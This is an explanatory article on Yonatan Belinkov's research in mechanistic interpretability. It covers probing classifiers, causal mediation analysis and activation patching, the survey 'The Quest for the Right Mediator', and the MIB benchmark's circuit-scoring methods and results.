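# Yonatan Belinkov on grounding causal interpretability and benchmarking mechanistic methods

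## What problem were Belinkov and his co-authors trying to solve?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, has studied the insides of language-processing networks since his doctorate at MIT, and has co-written two papers on the state of the field. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) surveys the research on language models and proposes a common causal vocabulary for it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, models and scores for testing competing methods. Both papers start from the complaint that researchers keep publishing new ways to look inside language models and nobody can tell which of them improve on the old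 ones.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for each token. Both works use "neuron" to mean a single entry in any hidden vector, though some researchers reserve the word for a narrower class of units.

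A layer usually has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", a model needs attention heads to bring the name forward from the start of the sentence. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum of the original input and the outputs of earlier layers. Later layers take their input from that sum, so distant parts of the model can affect one another.

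A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a hidden vector. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a task. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers re-express hidden vectors in new coordinates, called features, each of which ideally matches one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden vector from only a few of many possible features.

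### Why nobody could compare results

Mueller and colleagues write in their survey that most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation. In the benchmark paper, Mueller and colleagues observe that papers introducing a method or a metric tend to rely on one or two tasks and one or two models. Earlier benchmarks covered single families of methods or narrow domains. SAEBench, for instance, compares sparse autoencoders only with other sparse autoencoders.

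For example, two studies of circuits used different definitions of faithfulness, the usual measure of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for. In 2023, Wang and colleagues, who studied the Mary-and-John task, defined it as the difference between the circuit's score on the task and the full model's. In 2025, Marks and colleagues defined it as the share of the full model's score that the circuit recovers, with both scores measured from the score that remains when every component is knocked out.

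Suppose one circuit scores 3 and its full model scores 4, while a circuit in another model scores 8 and that full model scores 10. Both models score 0 with everything knocked out. The first circuit looks better if we compare differences (1 versus 2), but the second looks better if we compare ratios (0.75 versus 0.8). If one team publishes only the difference of 1 and the other only the ratio of 0.8, a reader can't rank the circuits or the methods that found them.

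Relying on one small model adds to the difficulty. Researchers in the field often study GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. When Mueller and colleagues tested it for the benchmark, it completed 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences correctly, but it scored only 6% on simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, 3% on grade-school science questions, and zero on two-digit addition. Because the model can't do these other tasks, researchers who work only with GPT-2 Small can't find out whether a method works on them. Mueller and colleagues also warn that such a small model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones.

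The authors grant that a careful study of a single case can serve as a strong proof of concept. But it gives no basis for choosing between that method and a rival whose inventors picked a different task, model and definition of success.

Other researchers had reached a similar view. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists validating methods with benchmarks among the field's unsolved problems, though three of its 29 authors also worked on the survey or on MIB. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper of February 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that a new method in mainstream machine learning must show gains on established benchmarks before anyone takes it seriously, while interpretability has had no comparable pressure.

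### From probes to interventions

In 2017, Belinkov and several colleagues used probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's hidden vectors, to find out what machine translation systems had learned about the forms of words. Four years later, he examined the method itself in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a short article that the journal *Computational Linguistics* published in March 2022. The article explains what a probing experiment involves and how little follows from a good result.

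A model *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y*, and at layer *l* it produces a hidden vector *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*). The researcher leaves *f* unchanged and trains a second classifier, the probe *g*, to predict a property *z* from *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*). Suppose *f* classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and *g* predicts parts of speech. If *g* does well, the hidden vectors contain information about parts of speech. But the experiment doesn't test how *f* gets from its hidden vectors to *y*, so a probe can recover information that the model never uses.

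This had happened in practice. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's hidden vectors. Hewitt and Liang found a different fault by training probes to predict randomly assigned labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. Non-linear probes in particular did well on this task, so a high score on a real one may reflect the probe's capacity more than anything in the model.

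Belinkov recommends testing whether a model uses some information by intervening on its hidden vectors and observing how the output changes. He also reports two interventions that led to different conclusions. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden vectors. The model improved on sentences designed to test agreement, and they concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from hidden vectors by repeatedly training linear probes and removing the directions each one relied on. Properties that probes predicted well often mattered little for the model's predictions, and the researchers concluded that probes do not always identify what the model uses.

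"Can" and "not always" are logically compatible. The teams also studied different properties, and one added information while the other deleted it. They judged success by different measures, too. So moving from probes to interventions dealt with the objection about correlation but did not solve the problem of comparison.

This move began before the 2022 article. Belinkov had already co-written a 2020 study that traced gender bias to particular neurons and attention heads by intervening on them. The 2022 article drew together doubts that several groups had raised. Mueller and colleagues later included those doubts in their survey's history of the field. They wrote that researchers had rarely verified the claims of probing studies causally, and that this encouraged a search for methods that could support causal claims.

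Belinkov is last author of both later works, the survey and the benchmark, and Aaron Mueller of Boston University is first author of both. In computer science, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher. Belinkov's exact role is easier to establish for the benchmark, MIB, because it has a statement of contributions. He is the only one of its 23 authors credited with "Conceptualization", while Mueller, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe are credited with leading the benchmark's tracks. Everyone is credited with editing, but Belinkov is not listed under coding, baseline evaluation, dataset creation or writing.

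### The 2025 talk and the work on agents

Belinkov's own reasons for wanting better evaluation appear in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025), a talk of a few minutes that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI posted on 30 November 2025. He said interpretability is useful for gaining scientific insight, repairing faults efficiently, and monitoring emerging capabilities, which he left to other speakers.

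As an example of insight, he described his group's work on arithmetic. They found that a small number of neurons do most of the calculation and that each captures a small numerical pattern. The model therefore uses a "bag of heuristics", something between memorising answers and applying a general rule. As an example of repair, he described deleting personal information by editing the few neurons that promote the sensitive tokens. He also described suppressing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus, by isolating the SAE features associated with it and fine-tuning the model so that those features stay inactive. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026), with Belinkov again as last author, has since presented a method of this kind.

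Belinkov said that after some forty years of interpretability research, language models still made mistakes such as saying that half a decade is 2.5 years, and the field had done little about them. Its studies had dealt with simple tasks and small models, and had taken a great deal of labour. To scale up, he said, the field needs automation and AI agents, better core algorithms, and evaluation, for which he pointed to MIB. The abstract of another talk, Harvard SEAS's *AI Interpretability*, is harsher, saying that interpretability has "had little impact on shortcomings of these models". In a Technion profile from the same period, *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he says the goal is to control AI models to make them "more robust, efficient, and reliable".

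The talk ended with a promise of news about agents, but it did not explain why scaling up should depend on evaluation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026), with Belinkov again as last author, supplies the reason. Automated systems can produce explanations faster than people can check them, so the team looked for a way to check them automatically. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that earlier researchers had found. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its explanation, using about 14 tool calls. A second model, GPT-5, then compared the results with explanations that human experts had published for six tasks.

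On this test the agent looked competitive with the experts, but so did a much simpler system in which the language model received a fixed batch of experimental results and answered in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues then examined the test and found it unreliable. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary text examples, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent that disagreed with the published label might well have been right. Claude also showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task. As a partial remedy, the team proposes a score that is based on whether components can replace one another and needs no human answer key.

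### The case against a benchmark

That episode shows a risk of shared standards, since a faulty answer key in a common test misleads everyone who uses it. MIB avoids this fault because it scores methods by intervening on the model, not by comparing their results with published explanations. But its authors acknowledge a broader objection, that a benchmark "is a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". MIB's claim is that researchers should be able to locate a mechanism or a concept precisely and confirm it causally. People who want to do well on a leaderboard will work on that, perhaps at the expense of other things. For example, MIB has no score for human understandability, which the survey lists among the marks of a good explanation and calls the hardest to quantify.

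Mueller and colleagues took some precautions against narrowing. They deliberately chose two heavily studied tasks and two less studied ones for the benchmark, reasoning that endless work on the same tasks leads to gains that hold only there. They also keep a private test set. These measures make it harder to tune a method to particular examples, but they don't help a researcher who thinks the goal itself is wrong.

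Orgad and colleagues, four of whom are co-authors of MIB, come close to that position. They think interpretability should be judged by what it enables people to do outside interpretability research. They credit MIB with providing a way to compare methods where none had existed. But they also cite it as an example of work limited to predicting a single next token, when real use involves long stretches of generated text. They point to AxBench, a benchmark on which plain prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. MIB could not have produced that finding, because it compares interpretability methods only with one another.

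Belinkov did not sign the position paper, but "actionable" is in the title of his talk and he clearly wants both standards. Work can meet one without the other, since a researcher may locate a mechanism exactly and still be unable to fix the model, and a crude fix may work without anyone knowing why. MIB's choice of localisation follows from the view, defended in the survey, that a mechanism is a chain of causes from a model's input to its output.

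## What does causal mediation analysis add to the study of language models?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the illness. The drug has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug and the output to the illness. The mediator can be any internal unit between them, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

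To measure a mediator's effect, researchers run the model on one input but replace the mediator's value with the one it would take on a different input. They let the rest of the computation carry on and observe the output. This is a counterfactual intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. The indirect effect (IE) is the resulting change in some chosen measure of the output, *m*:

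IE = *m*(*x*, with *z* set to *z*′) − *m*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *z* is the mediator and *z*′ is its replacement value. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues subtract the patched value from the original in their equation, but a figure caption reverses the order. The formula above follows the caption, so a negative effect means that the patch lowered the measure.

### A worked example

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the method with subject–verb agreement. The input is "The key", the alternative input is "The keys", and *m* is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". They give no figures, but suppose the model produced these:

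| Run | p(is) | p(are) | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The key" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "The keys" | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| "The key", with one neuron's value taken from "The keys" | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Changing the whole input moves *m* from 0.50 to −0.50, a total effect of −1.00. Changing only the one neuron moves *m* from 0.50 to 0.20, so the neuron's indirect effect is −0.30, three-tenths of the total shift toward the plural.

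The result depends on the replacement value. Because "The key" and "The keys" differ only in number, this patch picks out neurons that respond to number. A neuron that detects the word "key" in either form would have about the same value on both inputs, so patching it would change little. If researchers set that neuron to zero instead, *m* might fall sharply, because they would have removed information the model was using about this noun. They might then mistake the neuron for part of the model's grammar.

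Setting a neuron to zero therefore finds more of the units that matter to a task, but also more that are unrelated to the question. The neuron may also rarely be zero in normal use, so later layers receive an unusual input. Many researchers prefer to set the neuron to its average over a set of texts, which removes the same information less abruptly. Others add random noise, which also finds units that matter for any reason and gives results that vary from run to run. Patching from a matched input is more precise, but it requires pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one respect, which are hard to write when a property has more than two values.

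### The 2020 study of gender bias

The method became popular in language-model research through *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of gender bias on which Belinkov was one of three equal lead authors. The researchers gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their example, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined an effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, so the total effect here is about 93.

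They built 2,873 such sentences from 17 templates and 169 professions. In each sentence, they kept the profession, such as "nurse", but gave neurons the values they would have had if the word were "man" or "woman". In GPT-2 Small, changing about 4% of the neurons this way had as large an effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings (the vectors that first represent each word) or the first layer.

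To study attention heads, the team used sentences that mention two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model continues with "was caring", "she" refers to the nurse, and if it continues with "was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer. The researchers patched each head by giving it the attention weights it would have had if the last word were "he". Patching ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. Many of the other 134 heads had an effect in the opposite direction, and the full effect is the net of all the heads.

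Vig and colleagues also compared patching units together and one at a time. For heads, the separate effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 Small, the sum was only 4.0, against a joint effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another. But part of the gap may come from using ratios. Two neurons that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1, but together they quadruple it, an effect of 3, even if neither influences the other. Vig and colleagues do report, though, that their results held under other measures.

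The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in two other models that, like GPT-2, predict the next word. Results were mixed for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. In one large BERT model, the effect looked concentrated under one way of scoring the answers and spread out under another.

Causal mediation analysis is better suited to neural networks than to patients. A doctor can't observe the same patient with and without a drug, so medical researchers need assumptions to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Vig and colleagues could run the same sentence through the same model with and without any intervention they chose.

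### Choosing what to patch

Mueller and colleagues group interpretability research by type of mediator, because methods that study the same type of mediator share its strengths and weaknesses. Earlier surveys grouped the research by method.

Full layers are the coarsest choice, and there are few enough of them that researchers can test each one even with a slow method. But a layer's output carries everything the model has computed so far. If we replace all of that output with the values from "The keys", the model continues exactly as if its input had been "The keys", and we learn nothing about how it represents number. Layers are more useful for narrowing a search or for editing a model. In 2022, for example, Meng and colleagues changed facts a model had learned by editing it at this level.

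Neurons are much finer units, and researchers can still list and test them one by one, but most respond to several unrelated things. Testing groups of neurons doesn't solve this, and there are soon too many groups to test, since even 20 neurons form more than a million combinations.

A model has fewer attention heads than neurons, and the heads show how it moves information between words. But each head outputs a whole vector and usually serves several functions. Heads can also be redundant. Suppose a model writes "is" whenever at least one of two heads, A and B, is active. If both are active, patching either one alone changes nothing because the other is still active. Each head therefore has an indirect effect of zero, although the behaviour depends entirely on the pair.

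A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another, and a subspace combines several directions. If a model stores grammatical number along that direction, patching either neuron alone changes the number only partly and also alters whatever else that neuron encodes. Patching along the direction avoids both problems. Directions often match single concepts better than neurons do, and a vector can hold more of them than it has neurons.

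Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Other networks store information in a vector's length, regardless of its direction. Mueller and colleagues think such non-linear units deserve more study because most current tools search only for linear ones.

The choice of unit also determines how researchers can search. They can patch every layer, neuron or head in turn and rank them by indirect effect. This needs no prior theory of how the model works, but it takes at least one model run per unit, so researchers often use faster estimates such as attribution patching. They can't test every direction because there are infinitely many, so they have to train something to find good ones, and what they train may learn a concept that the model never used.

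Distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained with supervision and needs a hypothesis about what the model computes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without supervision and need no hypothesis, which helps when the model does something unexpected. For example, Li and colleagues assumed that a model that had learned the board game Othello tracked black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues later found that it tracked "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", with the labels switching at every turn.

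### What makes a mediator good?

Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria for every study: sparsity (using as little of the model as possible), generality (explaining the widest range of inputs), selectivity (explaining the behaviour in question and little else), and faithfulness (matching what the original model does). A fifth, human understandability, matters mainly when people want an explanation they can read.

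These criteria pull against one another. A whole layer scores well on generality but badly on sparsity and selectivity, while a learned direction tends to do the reverse and may lose some faithfulness as well. The authors therefore tie their advice to the goal of the study:

| Goal | What matters most | Suggested unit | Suggested search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a model does something | All five criteria | Directions | Unsupervised, such as SAEs |
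| Test a hypothesis about how it does it | Sparsity, generality, selectivity, and whether interventions change the output as predicted | Subspaces | Supervised, such as DAS |
| Locate or edit an ability | Sparsity, generality and selectivity; for editing, performance on the task | Neurons, heads or full layers | Test every unit |

They apply this to a model that answers multiple-choice questions. To predict when the model will fail, they would search for directions without starting from a hypothesis. To correct particular wrong answers, they would start with layers or parts of layers. To test whether the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept, they would train a probe or, if they could write suitable pairs of inputs, search for a subspace. They don't recommend neurons or attention heads, the units used in the 2020 study, for any of these cases, and they think these are often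 a poor place to start in large models if computing power is plentiful.

The paper presents its advice as a set of hypotheses, and the evidence for them is mixed. Marks and colleagues reduced a model's bias more effectively by removing SAE features than by removing neurons. But Wu and colleagues found that directions learned from labelled data steered models much better than SAE features did. Hase and colleagues found that the place where a fact appears to be stored is not always the best place to edit it. Researchers therefore can't rely on indirect effects alone to choose where to change a model.

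Most of this advice was already in Mueller and colleagues' first version, posted in 2024 with the subtitle "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability". The published subtitle refers instead to "Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP" (natural language processing). The criteria changed more. In 2024 Mueller and colleagues listed five measures for circuits near the end of the paper: faithfulness, generalisation, minimality, interpretability and completeness (whether the circuit includes every relevant component). By 2026 they had moved the criteria to the front, applied them to all kinds of mediator, linked them to goals, added selectivity and dropped completeness.

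The 2024 version called for a shared set of models, tasks and measures. The 2026 version cites MIB, the authors' own benchmark, as one that allows such comparisons, but says that MIB measures only faithfulness and sparsity because these are the easiest to measure at scale. It says future benchmarks should also cover generality and selectivity, for instance by testing on unfamiliar kinds of input. A circuit that handles "The key is" might fail on "The key to the cabinets is", and a benchmark that tests only short subjects would not reveal the failure.

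### Does a mechanism have to be a chain of causes?

The survey takes its causal definition of "mechanism" from the literature on causation, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that many interpretability researchers use the word more loosely. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability": research that identifies causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, the work of a particular community that grew up around AI safety, and interpretability research as a whole. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from work that highlighted the pixels that mattered to a prediction, which made up most interpretability work on images at the time.

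Saphra and Wiegreffe count the 2024 version of the survey among a few works that urge a still narrower meaning, a complete causal path from input to output. They point out that few researchers have adopted this meaning and that it would exclude most early work in the field. A well-known example of such work is the discovery of the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" before. A complete path would also have to include how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the head's output into a prediction.

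The survey uses "mechanistic interpretability" in both a narrow and a broader sense. Its main text equates the term with extracting causal graphs, but a footnote defines it as any study that explains or modifies a model by studying its internal components. Only the broader definition covers SAEs, which the survey describes as correlational. An SAE's training does not test whether its features affect the model's output.

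This is a good reason not to use causation to decide who belongs to the field, but a weaker reason to relax the standard for claims. A researcher can use an SAE to find a feature that is active on plural nouns, then patch it to see whether the verb changes. The authors recommend combining the two methods this way, using SAEs to generate hypotheses and patching to test them.

### Is there one right explanation?

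"The Quest for the Right Mediator" says that the choice of mediator depends on the goal, although its title suggests that there is a right one to find. It also cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the possibility that no ideal or uniquely identifiable solution exists. In the earlier example, if either head A or head B is enough to produce "is", a circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Faithfulness and sparsity can't distinguish the two. A circuit with both heads scores worse on sparsity, although it is the only one that shows the model has a backup. It would score better on completeness, which the survey dropped from its list of criteria.

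In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller (the survey's first author) and colleagues use Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions to set out what each kind of evidence can support. The ladder runs from whether two things occur together, to whether changing one changes the other, to whether a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish a claim higher up the ladder.

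The main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, the layer contains information about refusal. If patching the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work the same way on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards).

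Joshi and colleagues also write that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This need not contradict the 2020 study, in which any intervention could be run on any sentence. Anyone with access to the model can see what a given patch does to a given prompt, but they can't tell from that result whether they changed only the concept they had in mind, or what the same patch would do elsewhere. The abstract of the conference version of *Position* is clearer on this point, describing counterfactuals as predictions about unseen examples.

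Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to say which explanations their evidence leaves open. They do not expect research to arrive at a single true explanation. If the texts in a study always change sentiment and topic together, for example, researchers cannot tell from any analysis of those texts whether a direction represents sentiment or topic. Texts that vary the two separately would settle the question. More varied interventions can rule out more explanations, though some may always remain.

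Few researchers seem to report their results this way. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to rule out rival explanations. Instead, the papers commonly used scores such as faithfulness to support their causal claims. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the sample is not representative. Two human coders found the same general pattern in a sample of 30, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

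Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification". They want authors to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. In the example of "The key", a researcher could report that setting the neuron to its plural value lowers the preference for "is" by 0.30 on that input. To say that the neuron represents grammatical number, they would also have to assume that the two inputs don't differ in any other relevant way, which they could test with other nouns and longer sentences.

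## How does the benchmark score methods that find circuits, and which do best?

MIB extends patching from single units to whole circuits. It keeps a circuit running on the original input and replaces everything else in the model with values from a different input. If the model still scores the right answer above the wrong one by about as much as before, the circuit accounts for the behaviour.

### Tasks, models and matched inputs

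MIB has one track for circuits and one for features, and both use the same four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence that begins by naming Mary and John, and should complete "John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the arithmetic task, the model adds and subtracts numbers with up to two digits. In the multiple-choice task, it picks the colour of an object described in the prompt. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) contains grade-school science questions, divided into an easy set and a harder one.

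Mueller and colleagues test circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They leave out tasks that a model does badly, and arithmetic for models that split numbers into digits, which leaves eleven combinations of model and task. They also trained a fifth model, with six layers and four attention heads per layer, to perform IOI through a circuit they specified in advance. They call it the InterpBench model, after the earlier project whose training procedure they followed.

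Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs. For IOI circuits, a third name replaces the second "John", making the sentence end "Bob gave an apple to". The new sentence no longer indicates whether the answer is Mary or John, but it keeps the same place, object and opening names, so patching from it removes little except the information that determines the answer. Researchers who chose their own counterfactuals would in effect be choosing their own tasks. For example, favoring Mary over a random name is easier for a circuit than favoring Mary over John.

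Researchers develop their methods on public data, then submit circuits, or an importance score for every edge (a connection between two components), to an online leaderboard that tests them on private prompts. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones. The leaderboard has 1,000 private prompts for IOI but only 50 for the colour questions, so small differences on the colour questions are less reliable.

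### From one circuit to a score for a method

MIB uses the ratio definition of faithfulness from Marks and colleagues. For a circuit *C* in a full model *N*,

*f* = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* is the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right answer and a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit with *f* = 1 produces the same gap as the full model.

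A single value of *f* is a poor way to judge a method, because it depends on how large a circuit the researcher chose to keep. MIB therefore has each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. It takes two scores from the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, so 0 is best. If *k* is the share of edges in the circuit *C*<sub>k</sub>,

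CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*<sub>k</sub>) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*<sub>k</sub>)| d*k*, with *k* running from 0 to 1.

Consider two invented methods, tested at only four sizes and with straight lines drawn between the points:

| Method | *f* at size 0 | *f* at 0.25 | *f* at 0.5 | *f* at 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

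For method A, the three strips under the curve have areas of 0.0625, 0.1875 and 0.5, which add up to 0.75. Method B scores better on CPR, but method A scores better on CMD.

Method B's curve rises above 1 because some components work against the right answer. If one group of components adds 6 to the gap between the answers and another subtracts 2, the full model's gap is 4, and a circuit with only the helpful group has a faithfulness of 6/4, or 1.5. This is a good result for someone looking for whatever helps the model do the task, but a bad one for someone who wants to know how the model behaves, since the circuit leaves out part of the computation. Earlier studies often mixed these aims, and Mueller and colleagues separated them by using two scores.

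Both scores give small circuits little weight. Circuits with up to a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the horizontal axis, although these are the ones a person might hope to understand. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half the model would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits in GPT-2 Small get these same scores.

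To compare circuits made of different parts, MIB counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges and a single neuron as a small fraction of them. Methods that select whole components therefore reach the limit on circuit size quickly, and they generally did poorly.

### How the methods choose edges

Exact edge patching measures the indirect effect of one edge at a time, which is slow. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that took more than a week, so they could use exact patching only on the smaller models.

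Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from the slope of *m*. Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the original input and 5 on the counterfactual, and *m* falls by 0.4 for each unit of increase. The estimated effect is 3 × −0.4, or −1.2. The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between the two values. If *m* is flat around 2 and starts to fall only closer to 5, EAP estimates an effect of zero.

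EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) measures the slope at several points between the two values and uses the average. If that average is −0.4, the estimate is −1.2, even though the slope at the starting point was zero. In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced the version that MIB calls EAP-IG-inputs, which blends the two inputs in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, blends the internal values separately at each layer, which takes longer. It comes from work by Marks and colleagues, including Belinkov.

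Another method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), learns a mask, which is a number for each edge that determines how likely the edge is to stay. It trains the mask to keep the model's predictions close to the original with as few edges as possible. Information flow routes (IFR) uses no patching and selects an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input.

### What the scores showed

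The table gives some of the CMD results from Mueller and colleagues. The last column gives AUROC for the InterpBench model, whose circuit is known. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing should give 0.5.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Colours, Llama | ARC (harder), Llama | Known circuit (AUROC) |
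|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best on average. The evidence is strong on CPR, where EAP-IG-inputs beats plain EAP in all eleven combinations of model and task. The evidence is weaker on CMD, where lower scores are better. EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.068 on the public test set and EAP averages 0.075, but EAP would be slightly ahead without the Qwen result on IOI. The lead is wider on the private test set, at 0.068 against 0.092.

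Exact patching has the most surprising results. It is the best method for IOI in GPT-2 but one of the worst for the same task in Qwen, and on the known circuit it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures each edge separately, while a circuit's score depends on replacing thousands of edges together, so it may discard edges that can compensate for each other. Measuring edges separately can't be the whole explanation, since EAP also does this and does much better on Qwen. UGS evaluates many edges at once, but it isn't the best method either.

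The scoring also favours methods that search for circuits using counterfactual values. When EAP replaced values with averages instead, its CMD on GPT-2 worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB also tests circuits with counterfactual values. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on patching, EAP did slightly better with averages (0.78 against 0.73).

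### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Belinkov was one of the organisers. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Its CPR for IOI in GPT-2 was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.30 for exact patching.

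Nikankin and colleagues, from Belinkov's group, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges that switched between helping and hurting. They then reserved a share of the circuit for the most helpful edges, filled the rest with the strongest edges of either kind, and used an optimiser to assemble the result. CPR for IOI in Llama rose from 2.08 to 2.39. On the colour questions in Llama, CPR also rose, from 1.05 to 1.22, but CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.14 of EAP-IG-inputs.

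Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method's CMD for IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. Exact patching showed a similar gap between the two models.

These failures contradict Arad and colleagues' claim that all the submissions matched or beat even the strongest baselines. Their claim that there was no clear winner is better supported. The combined methods have scores for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, as does the path method, while the edge-selection method has scores for nine. The organisers also present all the figures as private-test results, but the baseline figures are identical to those in MIB's public-test tables, so a difference of 0.01 between an old method and a new one means little. The organisers left the leaderboard open to further entries.

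### Can a faithful circuit be the wrong one?

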